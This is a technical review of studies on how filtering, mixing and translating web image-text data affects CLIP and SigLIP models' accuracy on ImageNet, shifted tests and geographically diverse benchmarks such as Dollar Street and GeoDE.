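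In *Quality Not Quantity*, Nguyen, Ilharco and colleagues (2022) found that a more varied mix of training images does not help with every kind of shift. They trained CLIP models on six sources with 5 to 15 million pairs each: YFCC (from Flickr), LAION, Conceptual 12M, RedCaps (from Reddit), the stock photo site Shutterstock, and Wikipedia. All six sources gave the same trend on ImageNet-V2, but their strengths differed on the other tests. Shutterstock did best on sketches, and RedCaps gave the highest effective robustness on ObjectNet, which shows objects at odd angles and against unusual backgrounds. LAION, Conceptual 12M and Shutterstock were well ahead of the rest on ImageNet-R, which contains art and other renditions. Wikipedia had no general advantage despite its careful curation.

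Nguyen and colleagues then trained on a mixture of 7.5 million YFCC pairs and 7.5 million LAION pairs. On each test, the mixture's effective robustness fell between those of its two sources. Using all 30 million pairs did not change this, and varying the proportions moved the result smoothly from one source's trend to the other's. Averaging the outputs of two models, each trained on a different source, gave nearly the same trend as training one model on both. They also proved, in a simple mathematical model, that a mixture is less robust than its best source.

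Adding a source can therefore make a dataset more diverse but the model less robust to a particular shift. The model trained on the larger mixture may still be more accurate, because effective robustness excludes the benefit of more data. Filtering changes the proportions of sources much as mixing does. The CommonPool audit found that stock photo sites had the highest pass rate of any type of website. If these sites resemble Shutterstock, a CLIP-score filter might improve results on sketches partly by increasing those sites' share of the data.

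### Removing images that resemble the tests

CLIP may also do well on shifted tests simply because its training data contain images similar to the test images. ImageNet-Sketch is hard for a model trained on ImageNet's photographs, but LAION contains millions of drawings. In *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?* (2023), Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues found that 3.1% of the images in ImageNet-Sketch have near-copies in LAION-400M, while only 0.04% have near-copies in ImageNet's training set. A CLIP model trained on LAION reached up to 69% accuracy on these duplicated sketches, but only 35% on sketches with no similar image in LAION.

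To measure how much such images matter, they started with about 200 million deduplicated LAION image-text pairs and added ImageNet's training images. For each test image, they found the most similar image in ImageNet's training set, measured by the cosine similarity of CLIP image vectors. They then removed every LAION image that was more similar to the test image than this match was, so the remaining data were no closer to the test set than ImageNet's training set was.

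| Images removed | Number removed (millions) | ImageNet | ImageNet-Sketch | ImageNet-R |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 68.7% | 50.2% | 72.9% |
| Too similar to ImageNet-Sketch | 8.3 | 68.3% | 44.8% | 69.4% |
| Too similar to ImageNet-R | 5.7 | 68.7% | 46.9% | 69.5% |
| Too similar to any of six tests | 12.4 | 68.1% | 44.1% | 67.9% |

Accuracy on sketches fell by 5.4 points but remained far above the roughly 14% that the trend for ImageNet models predicts at this level of ImageNet accuracy. Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues concluded that close matches explain only a small part of CLIP's performance, and suggested that CLIP learns more general features from large and diverse data.

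They also tried the opposite, removing the LAION images least similar to a test set. Accuracy stayed stable until only 100 million of the 200 million pairs remained. They then selected 100 million pairs by similarity to six ImageNet-based tests together, and a model trained on these roughly matched one trained on all 200 million. In their view, the dissimilar images act more like noise. But they used the same tests to select the images and to judge the result, so, as with DataComp's image filter, any harm to other subjects would not appear in the scores.

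### Removing a whole visual style

Removing the closest matches to a set of sketches leaves many other drawings in the data. A model could learn how line drawings represent fur and outlines from drawings of cats, and then recognise a drawing of a dog. The 2023 experiment did not rule this out, and some of the same researchers tested it a year later.

For *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (2024), Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues removed an entire style from the training data. They labelled 19,000 LAION images and 12,000 test images by hand as natural, rendition or ambiguous. Natural images are photographs or realistic computer graphics that preserve fine texture, and renditions are sketches, paintings and graphics with flat or simplified texture. The team trained classifiers on some of these labels and set the thresholds so that, on a validation set, 98% of the images selected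 for each style belonged to it. The classifiers then selected 57 million natural images and 16 million renditions from the same 200 million LAION pairs.

By this measure, more than 11 million of the images left after the 2023 experiment's removals (at least 6.4%) were renditions. CLIP's remaining accuracy on sketches could therefore have come from training on other drawings.

They then trained four CLIP ViT-B/32 models on 57 million pairs each and tested them on the ImageNet and DomainNet test sets, from which they had removed images in the wrong style. DomainNet is another collection of objects shown in several styles.

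| Training data (57 million pairs) | Renditions in training data | Accuracy on natural images | Accuracy on renditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural images only | almost none | 39.7% | 17.8% |
| Random LAION subset | 8–14% | 37.0% | 39.6% |
| Natural images, 13 million replaced | 23% | 39.0% | 40.8% |
| Natural images, 16 million replaced | 28% | 38.6% | 42.1% |

Without renditions in its training data, the model lost more than half its accuracy on renditions but none on natural images. Its effective robustness matched that of other LAION models on ObjectNet and similar tests but was well below theirs on sketches and art. Adding more photographs did not close the gap, as accuracy on most rendition tests stayed at around 40% of that of a model trained on a random subset of the same size, for datasets from 4 million to 57 million pairs.

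Replacing 13 million photographs in the natural-only dataset with renditions restored the lost accuracy, even though the dataset still lacked ambiguous images, such as collages and pictures of text. The absence of ambiguous images therefore does not explain the loss.

Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues conclude that CLIP appears to generalise to new styles because it has already seen those styles in its web-scale training data. Natural images helped a little, as models trained on more of them needed far fewer renditions to reach the same accuracy on drawings. But a small number of renditions improved performance on drawings more than a much larger number of photographs did.

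Filtering seems risky mainly when it removes nearly all of a style. The random subset contained at most 14% clear renditions, and doubling or tripling that share raised accuracy on renditions by only one to three points. A filter that makes drawings somewhat scarcer may therefore do little harm, although the comparison is imperfect because the random subset also contained ambiguous images.

These results may also explain why DataComp's image-cluster filters fell below the unfiltered trend. With less strict classifier thresholds, renditions make up about 14% of the deduplicated LAION data but 1% of ImageNet's training set, so a filter that keeps clusters near ImageNet images probably discards many renditions. The 1.1-point shortfall is small compared with the 22 points lost by removing almost all renditions, so either the filter must keep many of them or a small number must be enough for the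 CLIP model.

### Why a more accurate CLIP can be a worse filter

The filters so far mostly use OpenAI's CLIP models to compute scores. Newer CLIP models are more accurate on ImageNet, but that does not necessarily make them better filters. In *Data Filtering Networks*, Fang, Jose and colleagues (2023) used a range of CLIP models to filter DataComp's 128-million-pair pool and trained a new model on each selection. The filtering model's ImageNet accuracy did not predict the new model's accuracy. One filtering model scored 30% lower on ImageNet than OpenAI's models but filtered just as well.

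The quality of the teacher's training data mattered much more. Fang, Jose and colleagues trained several teachers on 10 million pairs each. The first used only Conceptual 12M, a relatively clean dataset, and the others replaced a growing share of it with unfiltered pairs from Common Crawl. The teachers' own ImageNet accuracy declined gradually as that share rose. But including even a small share of unfiltered pairs reduced their value as filters, leaving their selections only slightly better than the unfiltered pool.

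This may happen because classifying and filtering use the scores differently. CLIP classifies a photograph of a bicycle correctly if it scores "bicycle" above the other class names. Filtering a pool requires it to give low scores to captions that don't fit, and its scores have to be comparable across millions of different images. A model trained on file names might score "bicycle" above "car" for the photograph but also give "IMG_2187.jpg" a fairly high score. It would then classify the photograph correctly but fail to remove it from the pool when the file name is its caption.

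A filter trained on a small, clean dataset can therefore select useful training data. When a filter trained on about 30 million pairs from Conceptual Captions, Conceptual 12M and Shutterstock selected data from the 128-million-pair pool, a model trained on that selection reached 30.7% on ImageNet. Using an OpenAI model trained on 400 million pairs as the filter gave 28.5%. Filters that score both image and text did better than those that score images alone. With Conceptual 12M as the example of good data, a CLIP filter gave 28.9%, while the better of two image-only classifiers gave 21.8%.

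Fang, Jose and colleagues trained their best filter on 357 million images with human-checked captions, then trained it further on ImageNet and two sets of captioned photographs, COCO and Flickr30k. They used it to score CommonPool and kept the top 15%. At DataComp's largest scale, training on this selection gave 81.4% accuracy on ImageNet, compared with 79.2% for DataComp-1B, and 68.8% on shifted images, compared with 67.9%.

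Fine-tuning the teacher on standard benchmarks raises the same concern as choosing images by their similarity to ImageNet. In the 1.28-billion-pair pool, it improved the resulting model from 62.4% to 67.8% on ImageNet and from 50.8% to 54.0% on the shifted tests. Before fine-tuning, the shifted result was about 1.0 point below the trend for DataComp's unfiltered models, and afterwards it was about 2.8 points below. The average over 38 tasks rose from 55.0% to 56.0%. With data selected from the largest pool, however, fine-tuning the teacher raised a ViT-B/16 model's ImageNet score by 3.3 points but lowered its 38-task average from 61.2% to 60.9%.

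Fine-tuning the teacher still generalised better than adding ImageNet's images directly to the training data. Adding the images improved results on ImageNet and ImageNet-V2 but not on sketches, renditions or ObjectNet, whereas training on the pairs selected by the fine-tuned teacher improved results on all five. Those pairs come from the varied web pool, so they include images unlike ImageNet's.

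### Mixing rejected pairs back in

OpenAI's CLIP does poorly on retrieval tasks involving Covid-19 and the word game Wordle, both of which became widely known only after OpenAI had collected CLIP's training data. When used as a filter, CLIP may therefore discard good image-text pairs about these topics. *Data Selection Through Iterative Self-Filtering for Vision-Language Settings*, published in June 2026, tests a method that needs no outside teacher model and never permanently removes a pair.

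The method alternates between training and scoring:

1. Train a new CLIP model on the whole pool for a while.
2. Score every pair in the pool with that model and select the top 30%.
3. Continue training on the whole pool, drawing the selected pairs twice as often as the rest.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3, making a new selection each time.

The selected 30% supply 46% of the examples in each round, and the other 70% supply the rest. A difficult but accurate pair stays in the data even if it isn't selected, so the model can still learn from it and select it in a later round.

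The main experiment used 11.5 million pairs from DataComp's smallest pool and eight rounds of training, with 102 million samples in total. Each figure is an average over three runs.

| Training data | ImageNet | Shifted tests | Retrieval | Average of 38 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All pairs | 9.0% | 8.2% | 14.1% | 19.0% |
| Top 30% by OpenAI's CLIP | 7.3% | 7.2% | 10.2% | 17.3% |
| Top 30% by OpenAI's CLIP, mixed with all pairs | 9.8% | 9.1% | 14.4% | 19.6% |
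| Self-filtering | 9.6% | 8.7% | 14.5% | 19.2% |
| New model trained on the final self-filtered mix | 9.9% | 9.3% | 14.6% | 19.7% |

Training on only the filtered pairs gave the worst results on every measure. This approach had worked best in short runs, but by the end the model had trained on each pair about 30 times, so repetition probably explains much of the decline. Mixing the filtered pairs with the full pool did better than using either alone on ImageNet and the shifted tests. The 38-task averages vary by about one point between runs, so the differences among the three mixed datasets are too small to rank them.

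This result is not directly comparable with Nguyen and colleagues' finding that a mixture is never more robust than its best source, though the two seem to conflict. Nguyen and colleagues combined separate sources and measured effective robustness. Here the measure is accuracy, and one dataset is a subset of the other, so mixing them only changes how often the model sees each pair.

It also seems to conflict with *Data Filtering Networks*, since self-filtering depends on a model filtering better as it becomes more accurate. In a separate experiment, each of four models trained on data that the previous one had selected, and average accuracy rose from 13.5% to 15.6%. OpenAI's much larger teacher gave 15.8%. The two findings are compatible if accuracy predicts filtering quality among successive models trained on the same pool but not among models trained on different data.

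The method's main weakness is that it has been tested only on pools of at most 128 million pairs and with models that have low accuracy. The tests also don't show whether the pairs it keeps include the languages and places that a CLIP-score filter would have removed. The method makes such pairs scarcer instead of excluding them, which should matter most for groups with very low pass rates.

### When higher CLIP scores stop helping

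Even when a good teacher model scores the pairs, a stricter threshold eventually stops helping. In DataComp's 128-million-pair pool, keeping about 30% of the pairs by CLIP score worked best. *What Does the Caption Really Say?* (May 2026) reports a similar peak when filtering 2.2 million pairs from Conceptual Captions by CLIP score, even though that dataset had already been heavily cleaned.

| Pairs kept | ImageNet | SugarCrepe | CIFAR-10 |
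|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 7.4% | 57.7% | 45.7% |
| 80% | 7.5% | 57.8% | 46.9% |
| 70% | 7.6% | 58.3% | 45.7% |
| 60% | 7.6% | 58.1% | 43.7% |
| 50% | 7.5% | 57.9% | 42.5% |

In SugarCrepe, a model must choose between a correct caption and one with a small error, such as the wrong object or colour. CIFAR-10 is a set of small photographs in ten classes. The differences on ImageNet and SugarCrepe are small and come from single runs, but accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell by more than four points between the 80% and 50% thresholds.

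A plausible reason is that a caption can score highly because of one word. For a photograph of a dog on a red sofa, the word "dog" may be enough to give the caption a high score, even if the rest is wrong. Once a filter has removed the obvious mismatches, the score is a poor guide to which remaining captions are accurate in detail.

The paper therefore scores captions phrase by phrase. It replaces the main word of a phrase with a meaningless word that has the same number of CLIP tokens, so that "a dog on a red sofa" might become "a blick on a red sofa", and measures how far the CLIP score falls. For example, if replacing "dog" lowers the score from 0.31 to 0.22 and replacing "sofa" lowers it to 0.28, the average drop is 0.06. The method first keeps the 70% of pairs with the highest ordinary CLIP scores. From these, it keeps the pairs with the largest average drops, so that half of the original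 dataset remains.

On SugarCrepe, this selection reached 58.5%, compared with 58.0% for the top half by CLIP score, 57.8% for all pairs and 57.6% for a random half. On a test of relations between objects, it reached 39.6%, 1.9 points more than training on all pairs. But a random half reached 39.2% on the same test, so choosing these particular captions accounts for only about 0.5 points of the gain. Each figure is the average of two runs, and that difference is no larger than the variation between the random-half runs.

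Phrase-level scores come from the same kind of CLIP model as ordinary scores. If the model has not learned the word "hurdy-gurdy", replacing it with nonsense will hardly change the score, and the filter will treat an accurate caption as uninformative. The method may therefore find more detailed captions without keeping more of the subjects that CLIP has learned poorly.

### Images that contain their own caption

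A caption can also score highly because its words appear in the image. *Parrot Captions Teach CLIP to Spot Text* (Lin, He and colleagues, 2023) used text-recognition software on nearly 2 billion images from LAION-2B-en and found text in 54.6% of them. In a third of all pairs, at least one word in the image also appeared in the caption. Common examples are book covers, posters and advertisements.

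Lin and colleagues tested how much text in an image affects its CLIP score by erasing the text and filling the gaps with the surrounding colours. Images with text averaged 0.336 before the erasure and 0.297 after it. Erasing random areas of similar shape lowered the average only to 0.326, so losing the text had a much larger effect than the damage to the picture. Images that never contained text averaged 0.322. LAION's threshold was 0.28, so many book covers and advertisements may have passed only because CLIP recognised their text.

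Models trained on images that contain the words of their captions learn to read the text instead of recognising objects. Lin and colleagues trained CLIP models on 12 million LAION pairs selected in three ways. With a ViT-B image encoder, ImageNet accuracy was 31.4% for a random selection, 37.0% for images without text and 12.9% for images with text. Text unrelated to the caption, such as a watermark, did little harm. In a smaller experiment with 3 million pairs, accuracy was 13.2% for images whose text shared no words with the caption, about the same as for a random selection. When every word of the caption appeared in the image, accuracy was 1.3%.

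In another experiment, Lin and colleagues built subsets of 3 million image-text pairs, grouped by how far the CLIP score fell when they erased the text in the image. Subsets whose scores depended more on this text had higher average CLIP scores but produced worse models.

| Fall in CLIP score after erasing text | Average CLIP score before | ImageNet accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None (score rose) | 0.319 | 12.3% |
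| 0 or more | 0.339 | 7.9% |
| 0.1 or more | 0.351 | 3.1% |
| 0.2 or more | 0.360 | 1.2% |
| 0.3 or more | 0.376 | 0.6% |

A filter based only on CLIP scores would prefer the last group to the first. In *T-MARS*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2023) designed a filter to avoid this. They first examined 500 LAION pairs by hand. In about 40% of the pairs, text in the image matched the caption. This included 20.7% where only the text matched and 19.1% where the picture matched too, such as a wine bottle with "vintage" on its label and the caption "vintage wine". Removing every image with matching text would also discard these useful pictures.

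T-MARS locates the text in each image, covers it with the average colour of the surrounding pixels, and computes the CLIP score between the covered image and its caption. The wine bottle still matches its caption, but a book cover with only a title does not. The filter discards the half of the pairs with the lowest new scores, and the model then trains on the uncovered images from the remaining pairs.

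Maini and colleagues compared this filter with others on LAION subsets of up to 64 million pairs, giving each model the same amount of training. These are their results at the largest size with a ViT-B/32 model.

| Filter | Pairs kept | ImageNet | Shifted tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| None beyond LAION's own | 100% | 20.4% | 18.0% |
| Higher CLIP-score threshold | 50% | 20.1% | 17.3% |
| Remove images whose text matches the caption | 86% | 23.1% | 19.0% |
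| T-MARS | 50% | 25.8% | 21.1% |

LAION had already filtered these pairs by CLIP score, and filtering them again in the same way slightly lowered accuracy. T-MARS kept just as many pairs and raised ImageNet accuracy by 5.4 points, so the benefit came from choosing different pairs. In DataComp's 128-million-pair pool, T-MARS also beat ordinary CLIP-score filtering by 6.5 points on ImageNet.

But text in images can be useful if the model has to read. Lin and colleagues also trained BLIP, a model that can answer questions and write captions, on different sets of 3 million pairs. They then measured how often it ranked a correct caption first for images from COCO, which contains ordinary photographs, and TextCaps, where captioning requires reading the text in the image.

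| Training data | COCO | TextCaps |
|---|---|---|
| Random selection | 65.5% | 72.5% |
| Images without text | 66.5% | 48.7% |
| Images with text | 58.5% | 81.4% |

Removing all images with text raised the score on ordinary photographs by one point but lowered the score on images that require reading by nearly 24 points. Testing on ImageNet would not have shown this loss. Training only on the pairs that depended most on text, those with a fall of 0.3 or more, reduced the scores to 37.3% on COCO and 70.2% on TextCaps, so even a model meant for reading needs pictures that match their captions in other ways.

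## Training experiments on language, region and income

The training experiments described so far judged filters mainly by ImageNet and its variants. Three other studies trained models on different mixes of languages and tested them on photographs from around the world, such as those in Dollar Street and GeoDE. In all three, more data from non-English pages helped on at least some of these tests, but two of the studies reached opposite results on ImageNet.

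### English, global and translated data

Pouget and colleagues trained the same model on three versions of Google's WebLI collection:

- **English:** only the pairs with English captions.
- **Global:** pairs in all languages, with little filtering beyond the removal of sensitive and personal content.
- **Translated global:** the same images as the global version, with every non-English caption machine-translated into English.

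An English-only rule removes foreign-language text, which may be hard for a model to learn from, along with the images that came with that text. The translated version restores the images without the foreign languages, which helps separate the effects of the two removals.

Pouget and colleagues trained SigLIP, Google's variant of CLIP, which classifies each pairing of image and text in a batch as a match or a mismatch instead of comparing it with the other pairings. They trained three models on each version, with different random seeds, to measure how much the results vary by chance. Each model saw 10 billion samples.

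| Test | English | Global | Translated global |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google Landmarks | 43.84% | 46.18% | 49.46% |
| Dollar Street, naming objects | 48.52% | 48.82% | 49.96% |
| GeoDE, naming objects | 91.82% | 92.00% | 92.84% |
| MaRVL, naming concepts | 68.30% | 69.09% | 69.96% |
| Dollar Street, finding the country | 17.45% | 21.51% | 20.42% |
| GeoDE, finding the country | 16.41% | 26.29% | 26.23% |
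| ImageNet | 70.36% | 66.81% | 68.23% |
| COCO, finding the caption | 59.28% | 55.81% | 54.00% |

The English models did better on ImageNet and COCO, and the translated global models did better on every other test in the table. All of these differences are statistically significant. The English models tended to mistake foreign landmarks for similar ones in English-speaking countries. For example, they labelled Iran's Milad Tower as the CN Tower in Canada.

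Without translation, the global data improved object naming on Dollar Street and GeoDE by only 0.3 and 0.2 percentage points, which is within the variation between seeds. The class names in these tests are in English, which puts a model trained partly on other languages at a disadvantage. The translated and untranslated versions of the global data did about equally well at identifying an image's country, which requires only the image encoder. The encoder therefore seems to have learned more about places from the extra images whether or not the captions were in English, while translation seems to have helped the model connect images with English names.

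The English-only rule also widened the accuracy gap between rich and poor households. On Dollar Street, the English model correctly named 29.9% of objects in homes with a monthly income of up to $200 and 62.4% in homes above $1,998, a gap of 32.5 points. Translated global data reduced the gap to 27.4 points, and accuracy rose for photographs from Africa and South America but fell for those from Europe and North America. This fits Basu and colleagues' finding that South America appears far more often in Spanish captions than in English ones.

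Accuracy on MaRVL improved for the Indonesian, Turkish and Mandarin concepts but stayed about the same for the Tamil and Swahili ones.

### The same comparison with a quality filter

The global data had passed almost no quality filter, so the results might have differed with cleaner data. To check this, Pouget and colleagues scored the pairs with an internal model trained on data in all languages and removed about 60% of them. They then trained one model on English data and another on translated global data, using a billion pairs for each.

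The pattern was similar. Translated global data raised accuracy on landmarks from 28.2% to 30.7% and on Dollar Street from 46.1% to 48.3%, but lowered ImageNet accuracy from 67.0% to 66.3%. Accuracy in identifying the country where GeoDE photographs were taken rose from 10.1% to 14.7%, but accuracy in naming the objects in them did not improve. The ImageNet loss was smaller than before (0.6 points instead of 2.1), though each figure comes from a single run.

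So the English-only rule still matters after quality filtering. The test does not measure the effect of the quality filter, because Pouget and colleagues did not train any unfiltered models on a billion pairs for comparison.

### Combining English and global data

A developer may want good results on both landmarks and ImageNet. Pouget and colleagues tried training on one version of the data and then the other, and also tried mixing the two throughout. The total amount of training was the same in every case.

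| Training data | Google Landmarks | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| English only | 43.84% | 70.36% |
| Translated global only | 49.46% | 68.23% |
| Translated global, then English for the last sixth | 45.91% | 70.33% |
| English, then translated global for the last sixth | 46.24% | 68.45% |
| Mixed throughout, five parts English to one part global | 46.43% | 70.28% |
| Mixed throughout, equal parts | 48.31% | 69.67% |

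Finishing training on English data restored the lost ImageNet accuracy but erased nearly two thirds of the gain on landmarks. An equal mix kept most of the landmark gain but lowered ImageNet accuracy by 0.7 points. Finishing on English has the advantage of being able to start from an existing model. Pouget and colleagues found that 50,000 training steps were often enough, less than a twelfth of what a new model needs.

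The model trained on English data first and global data last did about as well on landmarks as the one that finished with English, but scored almost two points lower on ImageNet. The data used last in training has a large influence on a model's results, so a developer who filters only the final stage is still making an important choice about content.

Tschannen, Gritsenko and colleagues (2025) followed the advice of Pouget and colleagues when training *SigLIP 2*, a model Google has released, and took 90% of the training pairs from English web pages and 10% from non-English ones. SigLIP 2 scored 55.2% on Dollar Street, compared with 52.1% for a SigLIP model of the same size, and its accuracy at identifying the region of GeoDE photographs was 44.4%, compared with 36.2%. But SigLIP 2 also has several new training objectives, so the mixture may not be the cause. When Tschannen and colleagues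 broke the results down by income and region, they found very small benefits or none.

*SEA-CLIP-Tiny* (2026) presents a small model for Southeast Asian languages. Training on a mix of regional and general data gave the best results on regional retrieval, while training only on regional data gave low accuracy on ImageNet.

### Translating captions before filtering

The CommonPool audit showed that CLIP scores can favour English captions even when the filter has no language rule. In *Multilingual Diversity Improves Vision-Language Representations*, Nguyen, Wallingford and colleagues (2024) tested one remedy, translating every caption into English before filtering.

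The researchers used DataComp's pool of 128 million pairs, NLLB (an open translation model covering 200 languages), and a public data filtering network to score the pairs. They trained a CLIP ViT-B/32 model on each selection for 128 million samples and chose the threshold that gave the best average over DataComp's 38 tasks.

| Training data | Pairs (millions) | ImageNet | GeoDE, worst region | Average of 38 tasks |
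|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original captions, filtered | 25.6 | 31.6% | 68.8% | 35.0% |
| English originals only, filtered | 16.0 | 28.3% | 66.6% | 32.7% |
| Translated captions, filtered | 25.6 | 32.9% | 70.9% | 35.9% |
| Both filtered selections together | 51.2 | 33.6% | 72.5% | 36.1% |

Translation raised ImageNet accuracy by 1.3 points and accuracy in GeoDE's worst region by 2.1 points. Training on both selections together raised both scores further. The larger number of pairs does not explain this gain, because keeping 51.2 million pairs with their original captions gave only 26.7% on ImageNet. When OpenAI's CLIP scored the pairs, translation also raised ImageNet accuracy, from 27.3% to 29.2% with the top 30% of the pool.

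Training on the filtering network's top 30% produced an average gain of 4.2 points across regions on GeoDE. The gain was largest in Africa, at 5.5 points, followed by Europe. Nguyen and colleagues had not expected Africa to gain the most, because few of the added captions were in African languages. Languages such as French, Portuguese and Arabic are used in both African and non-African countries, so a caption's language may be a poor predictor of which regions its image helps with.

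The study also helps to answer a question that the CommonPool audit left open: whether captions in other languages fail because they describe their images badly or because the teacher cannot understand them. About 40 million of the pool's captions are in English. The counts that Nguyen and colleagues report for the top 20% of the pool give these pass rates:

| Captions | Pass rate before translation | Pass rate after translation |
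|---|---|---|
| English | 37% | 28% |
| Other languages | 12% | 17% |

Translation reduced the gap from 25 points to 11, which suggests that more than half of it came from the language of the captions rather than how well they fit their images. The remaining gap could reflect worse captions or translation errors. English captions still passed more often after translation, but their share of the selection fell from 58% to 43%.

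### Changing the captions but keeping the images

Translating before filtering changes both the text and which images are kept. About a third of the images kept with translation were not kept without it. Nguyen and colleagues ran two controls to find out which change mattered.

| Training data | ImageNet | GeoDE, worst region | Average of 38 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images chosen by original captions, with those captions | 31.6% | 68.8% | 35.0% |
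| The same images, with translated captions | 30.4% | 66.8% | 33.1% |
| Images chosen by translated captions, with those captions | 32.9% | 70.9% | 35.9% |
| The same images, with captions written by BLIP-2 | 28.3% | 69.6% | 33.6% |

Translating the captions without reselecting the pairs made the results worse, so having all the text in one language does not by itself explain the gain. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that translation adds noise, because web captions are often strings of short phrases or mix several languages. In one of their examples, the software misidentified a Romanian advertisement for a double bed as Catalan and translated part of it as "Bedroom floor". The gain from better selection evidently outweighed the harm from such errors.

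The other control replaced the translated captions with ones written by BLIP-2, an image-captioning model. ImageNet accuracy and the average over 38 tasks fell, but retrieval improved from 29.6% to 35.0%. Nguyen and colleagues conclude that more varied images may not be enough without varied captions. They also call this control exploratory, because BLIP-2 had been trained on little multilingual data and may describe unfamiliar images poorly. Its captions probably also differ from web text in other ways, such as naming fewer specific things.

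Further tests showed that both images and text differ between English and non-English pairs. Using only the image, a classifier correctly identified whether the caption was in English 67% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. After both sets of captions had gone through the translation software, English and non-English captions scored 0.62 on a measure of text similarity, compared with about 0.96 for two samples of the same kind.

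With ten times as much training, the advantage of translation was less consistent. Keeping the top 30% of the pool gave 42.7% on ImageNet with translated captions and 41.4% with the originals, but the average over 38 tasks was the same. Keeping the top 20% gave 42.1% with translated captions and 42.3% with the originals. The results for the top 20% and top 40% of translated captions are identical on all five measures, so one set may be a copying error. Using both selections helped more clearly, giving 45.6% on ImageNet.

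Translating captions into English works partly because it lets a filter keep images from non-English pages. Translating English captions into another language adds no such images. *WAON* (2025), which introduces a Japanese dataset, compares captions originally written in Japanese with captions translated from English for fine-tuning a model already trained on global data. The original Japanese captions improved the model's knowledge of Japanese culture, while the translated ones reduced it.

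Adding more languages also does not fix omissions common to all of them. *Scale Can't Overcome Pragmatics* (2026) tests types of reasoning that captions rarely express, such as negation and the order of events. The model by Nguyen and colleagues did worse on these tests than a CLIP model trained on LAION's English captions. The paper concludes that speakers of all languages leave this information out. However, the LAION model had probably trained on much more data.

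### Why the two studies disagree on ImageNet

Pouget and colleagues found that adding translated global data lowered ImageNet accuracy, while Nguyen and colleagues found that using more of it raised accuracy. The disagreement is larger than the main results suggest, because Nguyen and colleagues' gain of 1.3 points comes from comparing two multilingual selections. Pouget and colleagues compared English-only data with translated data and found a loss of 2.1 points. The same comparison in Nguyen and colleagues' study gives a gain of 4.6 points.

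The size of the pool probably explains much of this. Nguyen and colleagues had only 16 million filtered English pairs, so a model trained on 128 million samples saw each pair eight times. Translation added good pairs that the model had not seen. If a third of WebLI's 10 billion images have English text, as in CommonPool, the English model went through its data only about three times. In that case, the global data mainly replaced English pairs that were still useful and closer to what ImageNet tests.

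The studies also added different data. Nguyen and colleagues filtered the pairs after translation and kept the best fifth, while Pouget and colleagues added translated pairs of every quality in their main experiment. When Pouget and colleagues applied a quality filter, the drop in ImageNet performance shrank but did not become a gain, which suggests that filtering alone does not explain the disagreement.

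The two teams also held different things fixed. Within each main comparison, all models saw the same number of samples, but neither team matched the number of distinct pairs between the English and multilingual data. Extra data in other languages can therefore help by reducing repetition or harm by replacing English examples. A fairer test would apply the same quality threshold to English and translated pairs in a pool of several billion and compare selections of equal size.

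Evidence from other models is mixed on whether multilingual training lowers English accuracy. *Meta CLIP 2* reports that earlier multilingual CLIP models did worse in English than English-only ones. But in *FG-CLIP 2* (2025), using Chinese and English data instead of English alone in the second stage of training raised accuracy on COCO's object categories from 71.3% to 74.9%, with smaller gains on other English tests. Both versions had already been trained on Chinese and English in the first stage. *Multilingual Training and Evaluation Resources for Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports that multilingual training did not lower English accuracy in models that combine an image encoder with a language model.

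### From 1 billion to 100 billion pairs

In *Scaling Pre-training to One Hundred Billion Data for Vision Language Models*, Wang, Alabdulmohsin and colleagues (2025) studied the effect of dataset size while keeping the mix of content the same. They collected 100 billion image-text pairs from the web, removed only harmful images and personal information, and drew random subsets of 10 billion and 1 billion. They then trained SigLIP models of three sizes on each dataset for 100 billion samples, which meant 100 passes through the smallest dataset and one through the largest.

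The table gives the results for the largest model, ViT-H/14.

| Test | 1 billion pairs | 10 billion pairs | 100 billion pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 70.4% | 74.4% | 75.1% |
| COCO, finding the caption | 51.4% | 58.0% | 57.5% |
| Dollar Street, naming objects | 50.0% | 51.4% | 52.7% |
| Google Landmarks | 52.0% | 59.9% | 61.2% |
| Dollar Street, finding the country | 35.4% | 40.9% | 46.3% |
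| Finding the Telugu caption | 3.6% | 26.9% | 34.7% |

Increasing the training data from 10 billion to 100 billion pairs made no significant difference on a group of mostly Western tests, but it significantly improved results on tests of cultural diversity. The largest gains were in identifying where a photograph was taken. With the middle-sized model, ViT-L/16, accuracy on this task rose from 35.9% to 41.7% on Dollar Street. With the largest model, accuracy in naming household objects and landmarks rose by only one or two percentage points.

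Telugu, a language spoken in southern India, shows why dataset size matters most for rare content. It accounts for about 0.036% of the web pages. If the pairs follow the same distribution, the smallest dataset has around 360,000 Telugu pairs and the largest has 36 million. Every model saw about 36 million Telugu samples, but models trained on the smallest dataset saw the same 360,000 pairs 100 times.

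The experiment also suggests that even a filter that passes every group at the same rate can harm rare groups. The random subsets kept the same proportions of languages and places as the full dataset, yet the models trained on them performed worse on both. A filter that removes 90% of a pool would have a similar effect, unless the pairs it keeps are good enough to make up for the lost data.

### Separating the language rule from the quality score

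Wang and colleagues also tested filtering by CLIP score within English data. They selected 5 billion English pairs with OpenAI's CLIP ViT-L/14 and compared them with 5 billion random English pairs. They selected a third set of 5 billion pairs with a classifier they had trained on unfiltered web data to recognise matching images and text. The table shows the accuracy of ViT-L/16 models after 30 billion samples.

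| Test | Random English | Selected by CLIP score | Selected by classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 75.7% | 76.1% | 73.6% |
| COCO, finding the caption | 63.0% | 66.0% | 63.8% |
| Dollar Street, naming objects | 50.6% | 48.6% | 52.9% |
| Google Landmarks | 55.8% | 53.6% | 29.8% |
| Dollar Street, finding the country | 27.5% | 17.2% | 12.2% |
| GeoDE, finding the country | 31.2% | 21.8% | 13.2% |

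Filtering by CLIP score slightly improved ImageNet accuracy and clearly improved retrieval on COCO, but it greatly reduced what the image encoder learned about places. This trade-off worsened with longer training. After 1 billion samples, CLIP filtering led by 3.5 points on ImageNet and trailed by 4.0 points on identifying the country where Dollar Street photographs were taken. After 30 billion, it led by only 0.4 points on ImageNet and trailed by 10.3 on Dollar Street. The shrinking ImageNet lead fits the earlier finding that looser filters work better with more training.

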